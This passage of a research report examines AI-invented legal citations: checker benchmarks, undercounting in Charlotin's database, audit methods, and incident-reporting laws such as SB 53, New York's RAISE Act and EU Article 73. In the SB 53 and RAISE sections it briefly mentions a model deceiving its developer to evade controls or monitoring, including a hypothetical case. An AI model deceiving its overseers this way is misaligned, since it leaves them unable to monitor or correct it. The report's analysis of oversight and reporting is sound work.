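Some false alarms come from gaps in CourtListener's database. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that its lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, the GPT-5 agent 25% and Claude Code 11%. Gemini, the weaker model, seems to have treated a failed lookup as evidence that the citation was invented.

The same gaps can distort a drafting tool's measured error rate. If a database lacks 10% of real cases, a model that never invents anything would appear to have a false-citation rate of 10%, and one with a true rate of 6.57% would appear to have a rate of about 16%. For this reason, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that researchers shouldn't report the share of failed lookups as a hallucination rate. Liu's drafting experiment largely avoids the problem because the team also used Westlaw.

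The better agents got around the gaps by searching elsewhere. In one test, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision, in CourtListener, but it found a federal court document that cited the case and correctly accepted the case as real. This method is sensible but becomes riskier as invented cases spread through court records. Castel's ruling in *Mata* has the whole fake *Varghese* opinion attached, and the order in *Shahid* relied on fake cases. A checker that accepts any court document as proof could conclude that these cases are real.

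#### Longer documents

Real briefs would also be harder for these agents. The excerpts contained an average of 3.5 citations, yet GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. It often repeated searches that had already failed. The longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations, which would take over 4,000 steps at GPT-5's pace. Even with enough steps, an agent that loses track of a few citations in a short excerpt may do worse with a thousand.

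Liu and colleagues did not test commercial checkers such as Charlotin's PelAIkan. Courts could use the same excerpts to compare these products before buying one, and should ask for the number of false alarms as well as the number of errors found.

### Whether a case supports the claim

Checking whether a case supports what a brief says about it is harder than checking that the case exists. Demir and Canbaz (2026) studied the harder task in *When Citations Mislead?*. They gave seven models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. For each claim, the models had to decide whether the decision supported it, contradicted it or didn't address it.

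The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. But all seven models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions. Overall, they accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. Rates for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% to 48.8% by model.

Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the statute, which covers that offence, so the researchers counted it as an error when the checker accepted the claim. A lawyer might reasonably call the claim accurate. Still, it is dangerous for a checker to fill gaps from its general knowledge when its task is to verify what a particular court wrote.

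The seven models often failed on different claims, and all seven failed on only eight. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes.

The agents in Liu's test had to find each opinion before they could judge a description of it. The search may account for much of the difficulty, since the best model here did very well when given the right opinion.

#### When none of the options is right

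In October 2026, Demir tested a related failure that can occur when a model has no correct authority to choose. He took 5,314 passages from American court opinions that cite a case and state its holding, removed the holding, and offered five possible holdings plus "none of these". For 1,670 of the passages, he had replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

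Six generative models still picked a holding in many of those passages, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 5.5 picked one in 81%, but it wrongly chose "none of these" in fewer than 3% of the passages where a correct holding was available. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting above none, so the results don't show how a flagship model would do with more reasoning.

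A multiple-choice question also differs from a search for cases because the model can't open the cited decision. But the test resembles what happens when a filer asks for authority that doesn't exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases supporting an argument that the court later rejected, and he needed to learn that it couldn't find any. Demir cites research suggesting that models guess because their training and testing reward a lucky guess more than "I don't know".

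He also tried checking Gemini's answers with a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the passages in this comparison. When he accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That seems worthwhile for a court filing, where a wrong citation does far more harm than an extra lookup.

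### What laboratory prompts leave out

Researchers usually give models clear questions with the relevant facts already sorted, which people without lawyers often can't do. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal tests therefore measure AI tools at their best. They added typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions, and three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate. The experiment was very small, used old models and did not measure invented citations, but it suggests that rates measured with tidy prompts may not apply when, for example, a frightened tenant describes an eviction.

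Real users also make follow-up requests. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for "more cases" after it had given him some, and Wilkins asked Claude to replace quotations that his clerk had found to be false. A test with a single well-written request can't measure how much follow-up requests like these raise the error rate.

These experiments measure drafts, but what reaches a court also depends on what a person does with the draft. A more accurate tool could lead to more bad filings if people checked its work less. In the 20-citation example, 74% of briefs from the worse tool and 22% from the better one contained a false citation. If filers skipped the check on 5% of the worse tool's briefs, 3.7% of its briefs would reach a court with a false citation. If they trusted the better tool more and skipped the check on 20% of its briefs, the figure would be 4.4%. These rates of skipped checks are hypothetical,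 but the research on automation makes the pattern plausible.

A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues comes closer to real use because it tested people as well as software. It involved 127 law students, and LLRX reports that those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves documents before it writes, produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students without AI. This is encouraging, but the students had no client or court deadline, and practising lawyers may check less carefully after months of using a tool without a problem.

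## How many false citations go unrecorded

Researchers can calculate an error rate from an experiment because they check every document in it, but nobody checks every court filing. A filing gets an entry in Charlotin's database only if someone drafts it with AI, the draft contains a false citation, the filer doesn't check the citation, someone else notices it, a judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The number of entries is the number of filings multiplied by the share that gets through each step.

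The shares below are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

| Step | Assumed share | Filings left |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | | 1,000,000 |
| The filer drafts it with AI | 18% | 180,000 |
| The draft contains a false citation | 30% | 54,000 |
| The filer doesn't check it | 20% | 10,800 |
| Someone catches the error | 20% | 2,160 |
| A decision discusses it | 50% | 1,080 |
| The database includes the decision | 80% | 864 |

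In this example, courts receive 10,800 filings with false citations, and the database records 864 of them, or 8%. If opponents and judges caught 40% of the errors instead of 20%, the database would have 1,728 entries, even though filers had behaved the same way. If opponents and judges caught 40% but filers submitted half as many bad filings, the database would still have 864 entries. Someone who sees only the number of entries can't tell whether the filers' behavior or the detection rate has changed.

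The table also treats each ruling as covering one filing. Rulings often cover several, so the database would have somewhat fewer entries than the table shows even if the shares were right.

### How much of what people file is AI-written

The 18% figure comes from Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). They used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases. The share of cases with a pro se litigant stayed around 11% until 2022 and reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The yearly number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490.

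Cases also generate more docket entries than they did before AI. Pro se cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days by the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Some of these entries are judges' orders, but the number of filings that could contain a false citation has clearly grown.

Shah and Levy ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints per year, the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%.

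The 1,600 documents come from RECAP, a public archive of federal court documents, and include complaints by lawyers as well as by pro se litigants. Most RECAP contributors are lawyers, journalists and researchers, so pro se complaints are underrepresented. The share of pro se filings written with AI is therefore probably higher than 18%. The share of briefs written with AI could also be quite different, because complaints mostly set out facts and usually cite far fewer cases than briefs do.

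#### The dispute over the detector

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes the 1,600 documents as self-represented filings. Its criticism of the AI detector, Pangram, is more serious. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text, and AI detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. Detectors can also miss reworded AI text. In one study, paraphrasing cut a detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

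Shah and Levy's own data greatly reduce the worry about false alarms. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, almost all of them written before ChatGPT existed. This tests Pangram directly on legal text, but the sample contains too few pro se complaints to show whether the result holds for non-native speakers without a lawyer. The point about paraphrasing still stands, but it means the true share could be higher than 18%.

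Georgetown Law also doubts that AI caused the increase in pro se cases, and points to rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says nobody has shown that AI brings people to court who would otherwise have stayed away. Shah defends his reading in the same article, saying the timing and breadth of the change fit a new general-purpose technology. The paper itself makes no causal claim. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found a similar rise in pro se plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in about 2.8 million filings, which confirms the increase but doesn't show what caused it.

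This dispute about why people sued matters little for estimating false citations, because the estimate depends on the number of filings and the share written with AI.

Good figures for lawyers alone are harder to find. Hicks cites an industry report that found most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates said they used AI. But these surveys count people, so a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as one who drafts every brief with it.

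### From the draft to the ruling

The later steps are much less certain. The 30% estimate for drafts with a false citation is consistent with laboratory error rates, but those rates vary greatly by model and task. Nobody has measured the share of AI drafts that people file unchecked, because a filer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no public trace.

The share of false citations that someone catches is just as uncertain and may be lower in weak cases. Law360 Pulse reports Cohen-Sasson's finding that 47.8% of suits with AI-flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. When a suit ends that early, the opponent may never have had a reason to look up a citation. *The New Pro Se* (2026) adds that AI-flagged complaints are more likely to come from people filing for the first time, so opponents would have no earlier filings to make them suspicious.

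Even when an opponent notices a false citation, a court may never issue a decision about it. An article on LexBlog, a legal blogging site, describes a lawyer who found invented citations in her opponent's brief and told him privately. About a week later he refiled the brief with corrected citations and no explanation. If the judge never commented on the change, there is no decision for the database to include. This is only an anecdote, but the article recommends such private warnings as a professional courtesy, and lawyers who follow that advice make a recorded case less likely.

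### State trial courts

The largest gap is probably in the state trial courts. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, according to Shah and Levy. But by the UNC Law Library's count, only about 340 of the 1,058 American entries as of early June 2026 came from state courts, and about 720 came from federal courts. If state cases had produced entries at the federal rate, there would be at least 6,480 state entries.

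That number is surely too high, since many state cases concern debts or traffic offences and involve little written argument. But the database would be equally complete for state and federal courts only if state cases were about 19 times less likely than federal ones to produce a ruling on false citations.

Access to the rulings probably explains much of the difference. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* describes a Westlaw search that found eight opinions from federal trial courts, two from state appeals courts and one from a state trial court. State trial court opinions rarely reach Westlaw, so if a county court judge reprimands a filer for citing an invented case, nobody outside the proceedings is likely to hear of it.

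People don't seem to use AI less in state courts than in federal courts, either. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. That is about twice Shah and Levy's federal figure, though two counties near Silicon Valley may not be typical.

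### One recorded case per 41,000

The LexBlog article also calculates a reassuringly low rate of documented hallucinations. It compares the 955 American entries in Charlotin's database with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 in Docket Alarm, a collection of court records, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Those cases contain about 200 million filings, which works out to one entry per 209,000 filings.

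The article promotes legal AI tools made by Clio, a software company, but it discloses this and the estimate's two main weaknesses. The count includes only errors that someone caught, and most of the 200 million filings may have involved no AI.

The number also goes out of date quickly. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a later version of the article, raises the worldwide count from about 1,400 to 1,600 but keeps the same American count and ratio. With Vaquill's October count of 1,492 American entries, the same 40 million cases would give one in 27,000. The number of cases has also grown since, so the true ratio is somewhere between Clio's ratio and this one.

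To judge the risk of an AI-drafted brief, a lawyer needs to know what share of AI-drafted filings contain a false citation. None of these ratios measures that share, and it can't be calculated from Charlotin's database. In the worked example's imaginary courts, one in 17 AI-drafted filings contains a false citation, while the database has one entry for every 1,157 filings.

The estimate is more useful as a check on the worked example. At 864 entries per million filings, 200 million filings would have produced about 173,000 entries, more than a hundred times the real American total. So the assumed shares can't all be close to the average for the whole court system since 2023. Part of the gap exists because many filings are notices and forms that cite no cases, and because hardly anyone was filing AI-written text in 2023. The database is consistent with either of two explanations for the rest.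 Filers may check their work much more often than the example assumes, which would be good news, or opponents and judges may catch far fewer errors than it assumes, which would be very bad news.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to find unrecorded false citations is to check every citation in a random sample of filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did something similar for science, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, and found that journals and preprint moderators had caught only a fraction of the errors. This count doesn't depend on whether reviewers noticed and reported the errors.

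Suppose that 1% of court briefs cite a case that doesn't exist. A random sample of 2,000 briefs would contain about 20 such briefs, and researchers could then estimate the true share at between roughly 0.65% and 1.5%. They would not need to know who used AI or who didn't check the citations.

They could then look for those 20 briefs in Charlotin's database to estimate how many bad filings it misses. But if the database records 8%, as in the worked example, they would expect to find only one or two, which is too few for a precise estimate. A precise estimate would take a sample many times larger.

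An audit that size would need software, and the software's false alarms would inflate the result. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were "phantoms". That figure was withdrawn after a second audit, because software that reads references from PDF files can garble them, and a garbled reference looks much like an invented one.

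Court filings are usually PDFs too, and some are poor scans. The paper recommends reporting reading failures separately and verifying a sample of the apparent fakes by hand. Auditors of court filings should also check some of the citations the software accepted, because it misses errors too.

A random sample would also be hard to get. RECAP's selection is skewed, the official federal system charges by the page, and many state trial courts would be even harder to sample.

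### Errors from before AI

An audit of recent filings would also find mistakes that people made without a chatbot. The typing errors that Liu and colleagues found in older appeal briefs show that the human error rate isn't zero, but not how high it is. The checking agents read only short passages from the 245 briefs and missed some errors, and appeal briefs are probably among the most carefully checked documents that lawyers write. An auditor who counted every misdescribed case as an AI failure would also blame the software for many mistakes that lawyers made themselves.

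The solution is to run the same audit on filings from, say, 2019. If 1% of those briefs and 3% of the 2026 briefs contained an untraceable citation, AI could account for about two percentage points of the 2026 figure. The older sample is essential for false quotations and misdescribed holdings, but wholly invented cases need less adjustment because they were rare before language models.

### Comparing independent lists

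Researchers can estimate how many rulings the database misses without reading any filings, by comparing two lists that people compiled separately. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one list has *a* rulings, another has *b*, and *m* rulings are in both, the estimated total is:

total = *a* × *b* / *m*

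In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American entries, and Lexis had attached its notice to 889 decisions. No one has published the overlap between the two, so the table uses three invented values for it.

| Rulings in both lists (assumed) | Estimated total | Share in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,176 | 90% |
| 700 | 1,344 | 79% |
| 600 | 1,568 | 67% |

This would take little work, since it needs only the case numbers from each list. The middle row is close to the 80% assumed in the worked example.

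The formula assumes that being in one list doesn't make a ruling more likely to be in the other, which is doubtful here. A widely reported ruling will probably be in both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. An unpublished order from a county court won't be in any list, however many there are. Calculating the total separately for federal and state courts would help a little. Princeton's list can't serve as the second one because it isn't independent of Charlotin's.

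The lists must also use the same rules for what counts as a case. The British tracker kept by Lee, for instance, includes suspected cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in the published judgments of England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One of those concerns a police officer who used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, asking for "the most tear-jerking" version. This is a serious misuse of AI but not a false citation, so a researcher would have to remove such cases before comparing the lists.

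Even a perfect comparison would estimate only the number of rulings. Counting the false citations that no one caught, or that a lawyer quietly corrected, would require an audit of filings.

### What can explain the growth

Neither ordinary human error nor the increase in self-representation is enough to explain the growing count. Lawyers didn't suddenly start mistyping many times more citations. Federal pro se cases rose by 32% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in calendar year 2024 to 207 in 2025.

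Wider AI use explains more of the growth, but probably not all of it. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 7 of 200 complaints from 2024 and 21 of 200 from 2025, a threefold increase. With numbers that small, the true increase could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to sevenfold. Lawyer entries in the database grew nearly fifteenfold, so even with a sevenfold increase in AI use, an AI-drafted filing from 2025 would have been about twice as likely to end up there as one from 2024. The comparison is rough because it compares complaints by all kinds of filers with lawyers' filings of every kind.

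The remaining growth could come from opponents learning to look for fake cases, judges becoming more willing to write about them, or filers becoming more careless. Charlotin's searching probably contributed too, since he had to find the 2024 rulings afterwards. The available evidence can't separate these explanations.

The falling counts in 2026 could reflect better AI tools or a shift towards subtler errors. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. A yearly audit could distinguish the two explanations by counting invented cases separately from real cases that were misdescribed.

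## How AI incidents are reported outside the courts

A false citation enters Charlotin's database when an opponent or a judge notices it and the judge writes about it. The filer rarely reports the error. Outside the courts, two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), draw mainly on journalists' work. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to report some incidents to a state office, as does New York's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act creates a similar duty.

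Two American reporting systems are much older than modern AI. Manufacturers and hospitals report problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and pilots report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who checks it | What becomes public | Risk to whoever reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
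| Court record | Opponent or judge | False material in a filing | None | Judge | The ruling, usually with names | Little for an opponent; a filer who confesses can still be punished |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly using news articles | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | None | Editors, who don't investigate | Incident pages with names and links | Little |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Articles about actual or possible harm | None | Mostly software | Summaries and links | None |
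| SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | Yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers | No immunity |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers; the public may | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New state office | Yearly anonymised summary for officials, from 2028 | No immunity |
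| Article 73 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | The company, then a regulator | Nothing required | No immunity |
| US device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals; patients and clinicians may | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Manufacturer; the FDA reviews | Most reports, without patients' names | A report isn't an admission of fault |
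| Aviation reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Any safety concern | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection | NASA analysts, who don't usually verify | A selection, without names | Limited protection from penalties |

The last column matters most when people report their own mistakes. A lawyer who reveals that an opponent cited an invented case has little to fear and may recover legal fees. Without some protection, a pilot who reports having flown into the wrong airspace would give the regulator a reason to suspend their licence.

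### Collections built from the news

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. They then group all the articles about one event under a single numbered incident and name the system's alleged developer and user. They don't investigate, so the reliability of each incident record depends on those articles.

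The AI Incident Database lists *Farris*, the Kentucky appeal drafted with CoCounsel, as Incident 1572. The database covers every kind of AI harm, from car crashes to deepfakes, yet in 2026 it was probably similar in size to Charlotin's list, which covers only one kind. AI is unlikely to fail as often in court as everywhere else combined, but its failures in court are easier to find. Courts publish rulings that Charlotin can search, while most other failures enter the database only if somebody writes about them publicly.

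The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software, which collects news articles from around the world, going back to 2014, picks out those about AI incidents and groups the ones that describe the same event. It also separates incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Software can process far more articles than editors can, but it may misread a story or split one event into several. The monitor's counts also depend on what journalists choose to cover. If they lost interest in fake court cases, the count would fall even if lawyers filed just as many.

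In 2025 the OECD also published a common framework for incident reports, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance on Article 73, names the monitor and the framework as international efforts that the EU wants to align with. If governments adopted the same items, they could combine their figures more easily than anyone can combine Charlotin's list with the British tracker.

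### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
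- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

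The fourth kind does not require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. None of the errors in Charlotin's database would plausibly qualify as any of the four kinds.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The emergency office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the law doesn't specify how it should verify them.

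Californians can't obtain the reports through public records requests because, according to the legislature, their contents "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The office may share reports with lawmakers, but trade secrets may be removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the office must also produce a yearly anonymised summary for the legislature and governor. Few companies train models this large, so a summary that hides which company was involved may have to leave out most of what happened.

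A "large" frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report but don't face that penalty. The law doesn't protect companies from the consequences of what they disclose.

SB 53 protects employees of AI companies from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protection doesn't extend to outside organisations that evaluate models, and it's unclear what consequences will follow once a company files a report.

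New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

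Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company's engineers find strong evidence that a model deceived them to evade monitoring, and confirm it on 12 March. In New York the report would be due on 4 March, before the company had finished investigating. California's law doesn't define "discovered", so the report there would be due on 16 March if discovery means finding the evidence, or on 27 March if it means confirming the incident.

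Both states allow their offices to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California's law does not, so California's yearly summary could omit incidents that a company reported only to the federal government.

New York's reports are also exempt from public records requests, and its first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2028. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

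### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

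The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It must do so within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

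The provider must begin verification by investigating the incident and assessing the risk. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later investigation of the causes. Regulators then have seven days to take appropriate measures and must also notify the Commission. Nothing in the article requires anyone to publish the report or protects a provider that files one.

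#### When the duty starts

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a late change to the rest of the Act means it probably won't produce any reports until December 2027. On 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the Act was due to apply, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended text, printed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps the general start date and doesn't list Article 73 among the exceptions, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the provision's start date.

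The Omnibus, however, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, no system legally counts as high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73.

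The Commission made this point about an earlier draft in December 2025. In slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it explained that duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". Its example was Article 86, on people's right to an explanation of decisions. Extending the point to Article 73 is a fairly safe inference because both articles depend on the same classification.

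Even after December 2027, many systems will be exempt from the duty. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system on the market by then is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

#### Which incidents it leaves out

A lawyer's chatbot wouldn't normally be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The closest category in Annex III covers AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law. If a system sold to courts for that purpose invented a precedent, the provider might have to report it as a breach of someone's right to a fair trial. The *Mata* brief would fall outside this category. A European case like Judge Wingate's probably would too, because his clerk used Perplexity, a general search tool.

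Other EU laws already require reports about medical devices, so Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports about them only for breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar limit for financial services, where a discriminatory loan decision would require an additional report under the AI Act but an ordinary computer failure would not.

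Reports about some systems go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator. These are mainly systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, though the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that AI for the administration of justice is an exception. The AI Office must pass the information on to the regulator in the provider's home country.

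Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This part of the Act has applied since August 2025, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has stated that such a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

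### What American device reports contain about AI

Medical device manufacturers have been reporting problems to the FDA since the 1980s. They must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it recurred. They usually have 30 days, or five working days if the problem requires urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

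The FDA puts most of these reports in a public database called MAUDE, with the names of the device and manufacturer. It warns that a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm and that the number of reports can't be used to calculate how often a device fails. Under its rules, a report isn't an admission that the device was at fault, though a manufacturer that doesn't report can be penalised.

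In *More than algorithms*, David Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 events in MAUDE involving devices that use machine learning, reported between 2015 and October 2021. Of these events, 16% involved harm and 66% involved a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. For instance, a good algorithm can fail when a scan is blurred or incomplete.

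Mistakes in how people used the device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. The 7% figure may be too low, because manufacturers file most device reports and may never hear that a doctor misread a correct result.

The reports often have too little detail to show whether AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI features. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI, but 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to decide. The tool field in Charlotin's database has a similar weakness, though a device manufacturer at least knows what software is in its product.

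In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system can't properly assess their safety. They object, among other things, that its categories suit broken hardware better than a model that becomes less accurate because the patients it is used on differ from those in its training data. Such a model can keep running with no visible malfunction, so a hospital may have no single event to report.

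### How aviation protects people who report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

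The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then remove the identifying information and send back a slip proving that the person filed a report. Some of the anonymised reports go into a searchable public database, and the analysts alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. They don't normally verify what the sender wrote. NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a problem is.

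The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by producing the slip that proves the report was filed, as long as the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also not have been found in violation in the previous five years, and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. Even then, the FAA can put the violation on the pilot's record.

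Courts offer filers much less certainty. Some judges go easier on a lawyer who confesses, but the lawyer can't know this in advance.

### A proposal to make federal courts count

Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also founded the AI company Wickard.ai, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that Congress should require the federal judiciary to count the AI-related sanctions it imposes. The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which handles the federal courts' central administration and publishes their statistics, would be responsible for the count.

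Roberts models his proposal on bankruptcy law, which already requires the Administrative Office to publish yearly figures on sanctions and damages imposed on debtors' lawyers under Rule 9011, the bankruptcy courts' version of Rule 11. He argues that this duty hasn't interfered with judges' independence or discouraged legitimate arguments, though his only evidence is that it has existed for years. He would add AI-related sanctions and fee awards to the public reports required by a different statute, 28 U.S.C. § 476, which already cover matters such as how many motions each federal judge has left undecided for more than six months. The new figures would be totals, and the law wouldn't set rules for when judges punish anyone or how lawyers use AI.

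An official count would fix some weaknesses in Charlotin's list. Courts would have to supply the information, so coverage wouldn't depend on his spare time or on where his tipsters live. The count could include orders that never reach Westlaw or Lexis, and it would continue if Charlotin stopped. Uniform categories would also make it easier to compare districts and types of case.

The Administrative Office's figures would still leave out most of what Langham records. By his counts, money sanctions and referrals for discipline together made up at most 12% of the American entries for 2026 up to late July. The share would rise if the office also counted reprimands, removals and dismissals, but it presumably wouldn't count warnings. Nor would it count anything from the state courts. Roberts writes mainly about lawyers and doesn't specify whether the figures would cover people without lawyers,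 who account for most of the American entries.

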